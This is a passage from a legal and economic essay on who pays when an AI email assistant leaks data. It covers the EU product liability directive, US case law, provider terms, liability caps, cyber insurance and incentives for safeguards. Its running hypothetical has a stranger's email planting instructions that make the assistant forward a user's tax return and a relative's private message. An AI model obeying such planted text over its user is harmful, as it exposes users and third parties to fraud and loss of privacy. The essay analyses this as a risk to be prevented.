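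Under Recital 40, existing software also counts as newly made available when an update, or an AI system's continuous learning, substantially modifies it. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that "any substantial modification or update" after the start date may bring a product under the new rules. That seems too broad for ordinary updates. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, Article 4 treats a modification as substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, alters the existing one or increases the risk.

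Suppose the provider's assistant could only read and summarise mail in 2026, and an update in 2027 lets it send mail. If the provider had not foreseen this change, the update probably makes the assistant a new product, since sending mail creates the danger that Ana ran into. Replacing the model with one that resists more attacks probably doesn't, because it lowers the risk. Providers therefore have a reason to describe many possible future features in their first risk assessment, so that later changes count as foreseen, though a court might be sceptical of an assessment that lists every possible change.

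### Free software and version C

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The stated reason is to avoid hampering research and innovation. Volunteers who publish a program for free have no revenue to pay claims with, and many would stop publishing if they could be strictly liable to strangers. Ana therefore has no product claim against the developers of her assistant in version C, even if it deletes all her files.

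The exclusion does not cover commercial software. Software is commercial if its supplier charges for it, or if users provide personal data in exchange for it, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that builds a free program into its own product is liable for defects in that program, while the volunteers who wrote it are not. So if the provider in version A had built its assistant from the same free software as Ana's, she could claim against the provider.

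In version C, Ana also pays a company to use its model. Since software in the cloud is a product, that company is the model's manufacturer and could be liable if the model itself was defective. The company would reply that the model was safe enough, and that the danger came from a free program that gave the model access to an entire laptop. The reply is fairly persuasive, but Article 7 also requires a court to consider how a product can be expected to work with other products, and model developers know that customers connect their models to mailboxes.

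The model developer is therefore the only company that could be liable under the directive in version C. It still owes nothing under the directive for the forwarded emails, because Article 6 lists neither the fraud nor the loss of privacy as compensable damage.

### Is software a product in the United States?

American product liability is mostly state law, and it does not always make companies liable regardless of fault. For design defects, many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. If an email assistant leaks a private file, an obvious alternative is an assistant that asks before sending attachments to new addresses. But the court then has to compare the advantages and drawbacks of the two designs, which is close to asking whether the company was careless.

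Ana would first have to show that the assistant is a product. The Restatement (Third) of Torts on product liability, an influential 1998 summary of American case law, defines a product as tangible personal property. Other things can also qualify if people distribute and use them in a similar way. Software makers argue that they provide a service or publish information, and neither is subject to strict liability.

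Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms and eating poisonous ones. A federal appeals court held that the contents of a book are not a product, but suggested software that fails to work as intended might be different. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that an algorithm New Jersey used to help decide which defendants to release before trial was not a product. In 2023 a federal judge in California, handling claims that social media had harmed children, considered individual features, such as parental controls, and refused to decide the question for a whole platform. She asked whether each feature resembled something tangible.

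The leading chatbot case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had talked at length with characters on the company's chatbot app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let Garcia's product liability claims proceed. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component, the underlying language model. The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

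Ana's case fits Conway's distinction better than Garcia's did. Nobody would call forwarding a tax return an idea or an expression. The ruling on Google would also matter to her if the provider had little money and had bought its model from a large developer. But the decision was an early one by a single trial judge, who only had to decide whether the claims could go ahead.

### Why Ana's losses fit badly in America too

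Garcia's claim was about a death, the kind of harm product liability exists for. Ana's loss is financial, and under the Restatement a claimant can recover a financial loss only if it follows from harm to a person or to property other than the defective product. The same rule blocks many negligence claims over leaked data, and it is more firmly established for products. In *East River Steamship* (1986), a case about ship turbines that had damaged only themselves, the Supreme Court reasoned that buyers can protect themselves against financial losses through contracts and warranties.

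That reasoning is weak when applied to leaks. Ana had no chance to negotiate the provider's terms, and her brother had no contract with the provider. But the rule has no exception for people in his position.

Ana could argue that her data are her property and that the leak damaged them. Some American judges have accepted that people can have a property interest in personal information, but copying a tax return leaves the original unchanged. Even deleting files may not count as property damage. In a 2003 insurance dispute over AOL software that had allegedly disrupted customers' computers, a federal appeals court held that data and software are not tangible property.

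A claim is even weaker if nobody has exploited the flaw. In *Cahen v. Toyota*, car owners sued because hackers could in theory take control of their vehicles. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because no one had hacked the owners' cars and the claimed loss in value was speculative. Courts would probably also dismiss claims by users who learn from a researcher's demonstration that their assistant could leak their mail.

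### Should strict liability cover leaks?

The case for it predates AI assistants. In *Reservoirs of Danger* (2007), the law professor Danielle Citron compared a database of personal information to the reservoir in *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case in which water escaped and flooded a neighbour's mine, and the reservoir's owner had to pay without proof of carelessness. Citron argued that companies which collect sensitive data should be liable in the same way when it leaks, because they profit from keeping it and the victims can do nothing to prevent a leak. Citron's argument applies even more clearly to Ana's brother than to most of the people she had in mind, since he never gave the provider anything.

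Law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue in *Breached!* (2022) that the law focuses too much on the organisation that suffers a breach and too little on others who made it possible, including the makers of insecure software. Jim Dempsey, a specialist in cybersecurity law, proposed in *Standards for Software Liability* (2024) that software makers should be liable for well-known, avoidable flaws, with a test for other defects borrowed from product liability. His proposal is not fully strict liability, because it includes a safe harbour for companies that follow good development practices.

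When the EU's legislators wrote the new product liability directive, they left leaks to the GDPR, which already gives victims a right to compensation. They said they limited data claims to avoid too many lawsuits. That concern is reasonable, because two overlapping regimes would make every leak more complicated to litigate. But the GDPR is a poor substitute for product liability where the assistant's maker never handles the data. A separate proposal to make fault easier to prove in AI cases might have helped there, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

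The fear of excessive claims is also more convincing for loss of privacy than for fraud losses. If the flaw in version A leaked all 100,000 mailboxes and 1,000 users lost 300 dollars each to fraud, strict liability for proven financial losses would cost the provider 300,000 dollars, about 1 per cent of its yearly revenue. If it also owed every user 100 dollars for the loss of privacy, it would have to pay another 10 million dollars, more than 40 per cent of that revenue, before any claims from people like Ana's brother. A legislature could therefore add fraud losses to the list of damage without exposing software makers to claims from everyone whose data leaked, though Ana's brother would still receive no compensation.

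## How do contracts and insurance move the cost?

The rules described so far decide who pays when the parties have no agreement of their own. But in version A, Ana accepted the provider's terms when she subscribed, and in version B, her employer signed a contract with the provider. Agreements like these can limit what the provider owes its customer or require the customer to pay for claims against the provider. A company can also buy insurance against the costs it still has to bear.

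### What a liability cap would leave Ana

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover consumers outside Europe, limit the company's total liability to what the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months, or 100 dollars if that is more. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) have the same 100-dollar minimum but count only six months of fees. Google's general terms, which also apply to its assistant Gemini, have a minimum of 200 dollars. Microsoft's general consumer agreement has long had a lower limit of one month's fee, or 10 dollars if the service is free.

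Liability caps are common well beyond AI. According to ConductAtlas' *Aggregate Liability Cap at Six-Month Fees or $100*, a page on a website that tracks companies' terms, 292 of 352 platforms have a clause of this type, and the sample includes retailers as well as AI companies. TermScout, a company that analyses contracts, put the share among AI vendors at 88 per cent in 2025. But an AI assistant that costs 20 dollars a month may have access to the customer's tax return, unlike a music subscription at the same price.

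Suppose Ana had paid 20 dollars a month for a year before she lost 300 dollars to fraud. With a clause like OpenAI's, she could recover at most 240 dollars and would bear at least 60 herself. With a clause like Anthropic's, the limit would be 120 dollars and she would bear at least 180. If she had subscribed only two months before the loss, the limit under both clauses would be the minimum of 100 dollars. Microsoft's clause would limit her to 20 dollars.

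Ana might get even less. Both OpenAI and Anthropic exclude "consequential" losses, roughly those that result only indirectly from a failure. A provider would put the fraud in that category, because a criminal had to use the tax return before Ana lost any money. Anthropic also excludes direct losses as far as the law permits, and if a court enforced that exclusion, Ana would receive nothing.

The companies also make few promises that Ana could accuse them of breaking. OpenAI does not warrant that users' content will be secure, and Anthropic disclaims any warranty of security or privacy. OpenAI's terms exclude its privacy policy from the contract, which makes it harder for an American user to sue for breach of a promise in that policy.

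Some terms also restrict where a user can bring a claim. OpenAI requires users to take most disputes to private arbitration, and to do so individually. A user can opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and can always use a small claims court, which would suit a claim for 300 dollars. If the same lawyers file 25 or more similar claims within 90 days, arbitrators hear them in batches of up to 50. So if 1,000 defrauded users in version A hired one law firm, the firm would have to run 20 arbitrations instead of one class action. Anthropic's consumer terms send disputes to the courts in San Francisco and don't ban class actions.

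### Clauses that make the user responsible

Providers have also begun to write terms for assistants that can take actions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users of its dots agents "responsible for actions [the agents] take and content they share on your behalf". Users must also set appropriate limits and review what the agent does and whom it writes to. ConductAtlas recorded this change on 30 September 2026. Anthropic's consumer terms make the user responsible for "all Actions", meaning what Claude does in response to the user's input.

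These clauses clearly cover an action that Ana asked for or approved. If the assistant showed her the stranger's address and she clicked "yes", the provider has a strong argument. If planted instructions caused the leak, she could reply that the assistant wasn't acting on her behalf or responding to her input, because it was following the stranger's text. Courts in Europe and America generally read an ambiguous standard term against the company that wrote it, so she might well succeed. But Anthropic's terms also make users responsible for all activity under their accounts, which is harder to read narrowly.

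When a user enables an app in ChatGPT, OpenAI treats this as an instruction to send relevant content to the app's maker. OpenAI accepts no responsibility for what happens to the content there unless it owns the service. It tells users to enable only apps they know and trust, after reading the terms and the privacy policy, though few people will do this.

In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined how common such clauses were in 21 documents setting out the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat as of 6 November 2025. Two people read each service's terms separately, and the researchers then resolved any differences. All six services made users solely responsible for what the model produced, and none accepted liability for it. Paying customers got the same terms as free users.

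The researchers object that users can't meet this responsibility, because they can't see or change how the model turns their requests into output. They mainly had generated text and images in mind, but the objection applies at least as well to a leaked tax return. Ana can't test whether a model will obey a hidden command, and reviewing a message after the assistant has sent it doesn't get it back. The providers' best reply is that the user alone decides which accounts to connect and how much freedom to give the assistant. That justifies holding her responsible for the permissions she chose, but not for the model's inability to tell her instructions from a stranger's.

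Anthropic's American consumer terms go further and include an indemnity, which is a promise by users to cover the company's losses and legal fees from claims related to their use of the service. Read literally, if Ana's brother won 1,000 dollars from a provider with this clause, the provider could demand the money from Ana. A court might well refuse to enforce the clause against a consumer who was also a victim, and few companies would want the publicity of trying. OpenAI's terms of use ask for an indemnity only from businesses and organisations.

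### The employer's 2 million dollars

Business customers sign different contracts. The comparison below uses Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement. An extract on ConductAtlas shows that the January 2026 version of OpenAI's agreement has the same exceptions to the liability cap.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
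| Higher cap for leaks | None | None |
| Exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities, the customer's fees | Indemnities |
| Indirect losses after a leak | Recoverable up to the cap if OpenAI broke its security or confidentiality duties | Excluded |
| What the provider's indemnity covers | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| What the customer's indemnity covers | Claims about its content, its own applications or misuse | Claims about its data or misuse |
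| Disputes | Arbitration | Arbitration, with no class actions |

Suppose the flaw in version B leaked many mailboxes and cost the employer 2 million dollars in investigation, letters, legal fees and compensation. The employer has paid the provider 720,000 dollars in the past twelve months. Even if the employer proves that the provider broke the contract, the provider owes at most that amount. The employer bears the remaining 1.28 million dollars, or 64 per cent of the loss.

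Small differences in the facts change the result a great deal:

| Situation | Provider pays | Employer carries |
|---|---|---|
| The employer has been a customer for a year | 720,000 | 1,280,000 |
| It became a customer three months before the leak | 180,000 | 1,820,000 |
| It negotiated a leak cap of three times the annual fees | 2,000,000 | 0 |
| The provider was grossly negligent, and the contract lifts the cap for that | 2,000,000 | 0 |
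| The sending feature was a trial version, for which the provider accepts no liability | 0 | 2,000,000 |

Lawyers call the cap in the third row a "super-cap". Large customers often negotiate one for data breaches, but neither company offers one in its standard terms. An employer with 2,000 staff might have the bargaining power to get one, while a dentist with four employees would have to accept the standard terms.

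The last row matters because companies often release new agent features as previews. In its services agreement, OpenAI excludes all liability for these "beta" services and warns that they have not gone through the same security measures and audits as its other services. So the employer should find out whether the feature that sends email is still in beta before giving it access to staff mailboxes.

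These figures assume that the contract covers every kind of loss in the 2 million dollars. In *Silverpop v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016), a customer sued its email marketing provider after hackers got into a system holding the customer's list of about 500,000 addresses. A federal appeals court held that the list's lost value was a consequential loss, which the contract excluded. The cost of legally required letters looks more like a direct loss than lost business does. Under a contract like Anthropic's, the employer might therefore recover less than the cap.

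Both companies promise reasonable care with customers' confidential information, but not that a leak will never happen. An employer whose assistant followed planted instructions would therefore have to show which reasonable precaution the provider failed to take.

### Indemnities and notice

An indemnity is worth more than an ordinary contract claim, because both companies exempt it from the cap. But the providers' indemnities don't cover leaks. By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others had promised to protect customers against copyright and similar claims, generally excluding users of free versions, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. One justification is that the customer can't know what material the developer used for training. That reasoning would also support an indemnity for planted instructions,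 since the customer can't check how well the model resists them either. Providers would probably answer that the size of a leak depends on how many mailboxes the customer connects.

An employer that agrees to indemnify its AI provider can end up bearing the cost of a leak even when the provider is the one sued. Suppose the affected people sue the provider and win $500,000. Under OpenAI's agreement, the customer must cover third-party claims related to its content, which includes staff mail. The provider could ask the employer to repay the full $500,000, with no cap. The employer could resist, because many American courts require very clear wording before they let a company recover the cost of its own negligence. Anthropic's agreement gives the employer a stronger defense, because the indemnity does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of contract or violation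 of law.

The data processing agreement required by Article 28 of the GDPR also affects how the cost is divided. OpenAI (2025), in the addendum it has used since January 2026, promises to tell customers about a breach "without undue delay" but sets no number of hours. OpenAI remains responsible for its subcontractors, subject to the limits in the main agreement. The customer is responsible for certain configurations, and its choices in the product's settings count as its documented instructions.

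That last clause helps a provider whose customer switched on automatic sending, because the provider can point to an instruction to send email without asking. It helps less when the dispute is over who received the email, because the employer told the assistant to answer messages and the instruction to forward a tax return came from a stranger.

### What the terms cannot do

Ana's brother signed nothing, so no cap, disclaimer or arbitration clause limits his claim. The same is true of Ana's claim against the provider in version B, because her employer accepted the terms and she did not. The employer and the provider can agree how to split the compensation, even if the split differs from the one a court would set under Article 82(5) of the GDPR. They can't take away an affected person's right to claim against either of them. The new product liability directive also forbids manufacturers to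 use contracts to exclude or limit their liability to injured people for the few kinds of loss it covers.

The terms apply to Ana in version A, but European consumer law restricts them. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive's list of suspect terms includes those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the company fails to perform, or that force consumers into certain kinds of arbitration.

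In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court must disregard an unfair term and may not replace it with a milder one. This makes very low caps risky for a provider. If a court found a cap of 120 dollars unfair, the court couldn't raise it to 250, so Ana could claim her full 300.

Pandit and colleagues consider the terms they studied potentially unfair under the 1993 directive, partly because users must answer for more than they can control. This is an academic assessment, not a ruling, and an unfair rule about generated text would not automatically make a liability cap unfair.

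Providers already use different contracts in Europe. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. According to ConductAtlas, they too cap liability at twelve months' fees or 100 dollars, but only as far as the law permits. For a private subscriber like Ana, the cap would therefore still have to pass the fairness test. Anthropic offers European consumers a separate version of its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) through an Irish subsidiary.

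The United Kingdom has a similar fairness test for consumer contracts in the Consumer Rights Act 2015. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company relying on a liability cap in its standard terms may also have to show that the cap is reasonable, even when its customer is another business. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a faulty computer program made a council overestimate its population, which cost it about 1.3 million pounds. The supplier's contract capped its liability at 100,000 pounds, but the courts held the cap unreasonable, partly because the supplier was a large company with 50 million pounds of insurance. Ana's employer could make the same argument about a cap of 720,000 dollars, though that cap covers a much larger part of the loss. Anthropic's business terms for British customers are governed by Irish law, so the 1977 Act might not apply to them.

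American courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses, and often enforce them against consumers unless the terms are grossly one-sided. Under California's privacy law, however, a contract can't waive or limit a person's rights under that law. If the law covers the provider and Ana lives in California, a 240-dollar cap wouldn't stop her from claiming up to 799 dollars in fixed damages. The law also bars class-action waivers, but the Supreme Court held in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that federal arbitration law overrides a state rule of this kind. Ana could probably still claim up to 799 dollars, but would have to do so alone.

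The brother can join a class action, since he never agreed to arbitrate, though his claim is weaker without a financial loss.

In version C, Ana pays a company to use its model through an access key. Anthropic's commercial terms govern such keys and state that the services are not for consumers. If she paid five dollars a month, the liability cap would be 60 dollars, without a 100-dollar minimum. She would also have to indemnify Anthropic against claims about the data she put in, such as one by her brother. In the EU, she would still be a consumer despite those terms, because the 1993 directive protects anyone acting outside their trade or profession, and she was only managing her own mail. The free program's developers owe her nothing by contract, because open-source licences almost always exclude all liability.

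### What a cyber policy pays after a leak

After the provider pays its 720,000 dollars, the employer in version B must still cover 1.28 million. A cyber insurance policy typically pays for investigators, lawyers, notification letters, credit monitoring and income lost while systems are down. It also covers lawsuit defence and any compensation. Many policies include regulators' fines where the law allows, but in much of Europe it is doubtful whether GDPR fines can be insured.

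Suppose the employer's policy has a deductible of 100,000 dollars and a limit of 1 million. The insurer pays 1 million of the remaining loss, and the employer bears the other 280,000. In practice, the insurer often pays first and then takes over the employer's claim against the provider, so the provider's cap also limits what the insurer can recover.

Whether the policy covers planted instructions depends on its wording, because many policies require "unauthorised access" to the policyholder's systems. The stranger never logged in, but sent an ordinary email containing instructions that the employer's own assistant followed, leaking the data.

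American courts have faced a similar question about deceptive emails under computer fraud policies. In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), criminals disguised their emails as coming from the company's president, and staff transferred about $4.8 million. The appeals court held that the policy covered the loss because the disguise had worked by manipulating the email system. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), another appeals court denied coverage for payments to a false bank account because an email had been only one step in the deception. Planted instructions look closer to *Medidata*, since they manipulate the software. But an insurer could still argue that the software did what the employer had set it up to do.

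Coverage is less clear when there is no attacker and the assistant misjudges what to share. Li says cyber insurance would cover an agent accidentally revealing login details, while professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's services to clients, would cover an agent sending a settlement offer to the wrong person. Either policy could apply if an agent tells another agent about its user's clients. If a company buys the two policies from different insurers, each may say the other should pay. Li adds that agents often leave little record of what they did and why, so the company may struggle to prove which kind of event it was.

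Insurers ask about security before they issue a policy, and Ana's employer could also lose its cover if it wrongly stated that a person approves every outgoing message. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's policy, alleging that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to cancel it. Many liability policies also exclude debts that a company owes only because it accepted them by contract, so the employer's indemnity to the provider could be both uncapped and uninsured.

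### The exclusions for generative AI

Most businesses also have general liability insurance, which covers injuries to other people, damage to their property, and certain other harms, including publishing material that violates someone's privacy. American insurers often base it on standard forms from Verisk, an insurance data company. For 2026, Verisk introduced clauses that insurers can choose to use to exclude harm arising from generative AI. One removes all cover for that harm, another removes only the part that includes privacy, and a third deals with products and completed work.

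These exclusions matter less for leaks than the headlines about them suggest, because general liability insurers had already begun to exclude data breaches in 2014. Policyholders sometimes won under older policies. In *Travelers v. Portal Healthcare* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the insurer had to defend a company whose patient records had been open to anyone on the internet. A business whose policy still lacks the data exclusion could argue that its assistant "published" the brother's message by emailing it to a stranger, but the second Verisk clause would rule out that argument.

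An AI exclusion would do much more damage in a cyber policy than in other policies, because most companies expect their cyber policy to cover a leak. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under existing cyber, professional and general liability policies that don't mention AI. The industry calls this "silent" cover. It helps the policyholder only if the insurer doesn't dispute it, and insurers haven't charged for the risk.

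Some insurers now explicitly cover AI. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition added a clause to its policies that extends the definition of a security failure to those caused by AI. In 2025 Armilla, working with insurers at the Lloyd's market in London, began selling cover for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Trout's own firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also works in this market. The report describes the cover available so far as early and inconsistent, so one policy may pay for losses from planted instructions and another only for losses from an inaccurate chatbot.

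### Retreat or adjustment

Insurers are adding these exclusions just as businesses give software access to their mail, and Trout and colleagues warn that this leaves companies without cover when they most need it. They cite a survey in which more than 90 per cent of business leaders wanted insurance designed for AI. They also think insurers have reason to be nervous, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so a defect in one model could produce thousands of claims at once.

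Suppose an insurer covers 50 employers like Ana's, each with a limit of 1 million dollars. If each has a serious leak once in 20 years, at unrelated times, the insurer pays about 2.5 million dollars a year and can set its prices to match. If all 50 use the same assistant and a single flaw causes leaks at all of them in one week, the insurer owes 50 million dollars. The long-run average could be the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve to survive the second case.

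On the other reading, insurers are moving a new risk out of policies they never priced for it and into policies designed for it. They did the same with data breaches. General liability insurers excluded them, and companies normally bought cyber insurance instead. In 2019 Lloyd's told its insurers to make every policy explicitly include or exclude cyber risks, because policies that didn't mention them left insurers and customers unsure what was covered. Trout and colleagues recommend the same for AI. They think companies could buy cover worth billions of dollars by 2030, but only if insurers share data on incidents and agree on common standards. Many of the report's contributors work for insurers or for firms that would sell such cover, so its optimism deserves some caution.

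For a leak at a single employer, insurers seem to be adjusting their coverage rather than withdrawing it. Ordinary cyber policies still cover most of the costs, and some insurers have widened them to mention AI. Insurers are withdrawing coverage for flaws that hit thousands of customers at once. Even Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, at least for now, losses from failures at the companies that supply the models. If Ana's employer had a policy with that exclusion, and the insurer traced the leak to a defect in the model, the employer would again bear the whole 1.28 million dollars.

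## Do the present rules give developers and deployers enough reason to prevent leaks?

Contracts and insurance shift the cost of a leak after it happens, but the prospect of that cost can also change what a company does beforehand. Economists who study accident law treat liability as a kind of price. A company that considers only its own money will take a precaution if it costs less than the payments the company expects to avoid by taking it.

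### When a precaution pays for itself

Suppose a leak from a provider's assistant would do 20 million dollars of harm, including the provider's own costs. That is 200 dollars for each of the 100,000 users in version A. The chance of such a leak is 20 per cent a year, and a safeguard costing 2 million dollars a year would cut it to 5 per cent. The safeguard would therefore reduce the expected harm (the chance of a leak multiplied by the harm it would do) from 4 million dollars a year to 1 million. This 3 million dollar reduction is more than the safeguard costs, so the safeguard is worth having.

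Whether the provider buys it depends on how much of the harm the provider expects to pay for.

| Dollars per year | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to everyone | 4,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cost to a provider that pays for all the harm | 4,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Cost to a provider that pays for two thirds of it | 2,667,000 | 2,667,000 |
| Cost to a provider that pays for half of it | 2,000,000 | 2,500,000 |

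The provider breaks even on prevention if a leak costs it about 13.3 million dollars, or two thirds of the harm, through any combination of compensation, fines, legal fees and lost sales.

These figures assume that the provider pays whenever a leak happens. Suppose instead that it pays only if it was careless, and that a court would consider it careless to leave out this safeguard. Buying the safeguard then removes the whole bill instead of three quarters of it, so the provider breaks even if it would otherwise pay for half the harm, or 10 million dollars. A fault rule such as negligence can therefore work with weaker enforcement than strict liability. But it only encourages precautions that a court can recognise, and half-hearted testing is harder to spot than a missing confirmation step. Victims of leaks that happen despite the safeguard also get nothing.

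### Why a company may expect to pay much less

A provider can end up paying for less than two thirds of the harm even if no single gap in the law is large. If victims trace 90 per cent of the harm to the provider, claim for 90 per cent of that, prove 90 per cent of their claims and collect 90 per cent of what they win, the provider pays for about 66 per cent of the harm, just below the threshold. If they trace half the harm, claim for a tenth of that, prove 80 per cent of their claims and collect everything they win, the provider pays for 4 per cent, or 800,000 dollars per leak. The safeguard would then save it only 120,000 dollars a year.

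The source of a leak is hard to trace even in ordinary fraud. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) cites a survey for the Federal Trade Commission in which 56 per cent of identity theft victims did not know how the thief had got their details. Ana may be in the same position, because her tax return could also have leaked from her accountant.

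Most victims also lose too little to sue. According to the same paper, thieves took an average of 6,383 dollars per victim in 2005, but the victims themselves lost only 422. Banks and shops bear most of the cost of this kind of fraud, and American courts have sometimes refused to let banks recover it from the company that leaked the data. Many people whose private messages leak lose no money, and they have the most trouble proving harm.

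Liability caps reduce the bill further in version B, where the customer is an employer that could afford to sue.

Finally, a company can't pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. If the provider has assets of 5 million dollars, a leak that does 20 million dollars of harm can cost it only 5 million, so the safeguard saves it at most 750,000 dollars a year. Taking the risk would still be cheaper for the provider, even though a leak would bankrupt it. Insurance can correct this if the insurer checks for the safeguard and charges more without it. But a company with little to lose also has little reason to buy insurance.

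### Who can prevent a leak most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". When planted instructions cause a leak, that is usually the provider. The safeguard in the example costs 20 dollars a year for each of the 100,000 users. Checking ten outgoing messages a day, at five seconds each, would take Ana about five hours a year. At 15 dollars an hour, that is about 76 dollars, nearly four times as much, and she would probably stop reading carefully after a few weeks.

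Other precautions are easier for the employer. Unlike the provider, it knows which of its 2,000 staff handle medical certificates and complaints, and an administrator could keep the assistant out of those mailboxes in an afternoon. Ana knows that her mailbox contains her tax return and could easily store it somewhere else. Her brother can't do anything to prevent a leak, so no rule could usefully make him bear the loss.

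Model developers can train their models to resist planted instructions, which protects every product built on them. Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies which host and deploy models may deserve a share if their choices contributed to the harm.

A rule that makes one company pay for everything can give the others less reason to take precautions. If the provider always paid, Ana's employer would have less reason to exclude any mailboxes from the assistant's access. The GDPR avoids this in principle by letting a company that has paid recover a share from the others, though the contract between the companies usually sets the shares instead.

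Contracts are unlikely to solve the problem, because employers mostly can't tell a safe assistant from an unsafe one. If they could, they would pay extra for any safeguard worth more to them than it costs the provider, whoever is liable. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that requiring providers to disclose information is enough when so many companies share the responsibility. The brother also takes no part in the negotiation, so neither company has much reason to pay for his protection.

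### What studies of ordinary breaches have found

No study seems to have measured how liability affects leaks by AI assistants. Existing research covers data breaches in general, mostly in the United States, where researchers could compare states because they adopted breach notification laws at different times.

In their published paper, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimate that laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. They used identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from every state between 2002 and 2009, and allowed for fixed differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year. The effect is modest, and it may not come from better security. Notification letters tell people to block their cards and watch their accounts, which reduces fraud even if companies don't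 improve their security.

Kesari (2022), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, studied the effects of different requirements in state breach notification laws. He used identity theft complaints going back to 2000 and compared each state that adopted a law with a weighted mix of other states. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator reduced reports of identity theft by about 10 per cent. Requiring them to tell customers had a small effect, and so did giving people a right to sue. The last result is discouraging for anyone who relies on private lawsuits, but it is weak evidence about suits over the leak itself, because the rights to sue in these laws mostly concern late or missing notices.

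Kesari also found that laws which didn't exempt low-risk breaches increased reports of identity theft by 4 per cent, perhaps because people who get too many letters stop reading them. The EU plans to require reports to regulators only when a breach is likely to cause a high risk. Kesari's finding supports dropping trivial reports, but notifying regulators seems to be the part of these laws that works.

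Researchers disagree about whether breach notification laws reduce breaches. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) compared states before and after they adopted a law, from 2003 to 2018, and found no systematic evidence of a reduction. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* used a similar method and found that breaches fell significantly, especially at companies that relied on sensitive customer data. Companies subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. Counting breaches is an unreliable test, because the laws make companies report breaches they used to keep quiet, so the count can rise even as security improves. The results therefore don't justify a firm conclusion either way.

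The evidence about which companies get sued is better. Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti examined more than 230 federal lawsuits over breaches between 2000 and 2010. The odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times higher when people had lost money, and about six times lower when the company offered free credit monitoring. Defendants settled 30 per cent more often when the claimants alleged financial loss or a court had certified a class action. So a company can cheaply reduce its legal risk after a breach even if it did nothing to prevent it. Credit monitoring also doesn't help someone like Ana's brother, whose illness a stranger now knows about.

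Customers and investors don't seem to punish companies much either. In 2014 criminals stole 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, an American chain of home improvement stores. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) used 20 weeks of data to compare 188 Home Depot stores that had a branch of its main rival, Lowe's, within three miles with 114 that didn't. They reasoned that angry customers would leave where leaving was easy, but found no sign that customers had done so.

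The sales estimate is imprecise, however, and its margin of error would allow for a fall of more than 15 per cent at the stores near a rival. The estimate for customer visits is more precise and would allow for a fall of only about 5 per cent. The method would also miss customers who stayed away from both groups of stores equally. Hydari and colleagues cite an earlier study of another retailer, whose customers spent less through the breached sales channel, though the effect faded.

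Share prices show a similar pattern. One older study that Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti summarise found a short-lived fall of 0.6 per cent on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach. For a company worth 1 billion dollars, that is 6 million dollars, less than half the loss that would make the safeguard worth buying.

The best-known estimate of what breaches cost the companies themselves is also low. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) put the typical cost at about 200,000 dollars, roughly a typical company's yearly information security budget. Most incidents cost less than 0.4 per cent of annual revenue. A company that doubled its security budget would therefore need to prevent about one typical breach a year to get its money back. Bruce Schneier's *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* (2016) concluded that it often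 makes business sense to spend too little on security and pay for the breaches. But the typical cost is a poor guide to rare disasters, such as a flaw shared by 100,000 mailboxes.

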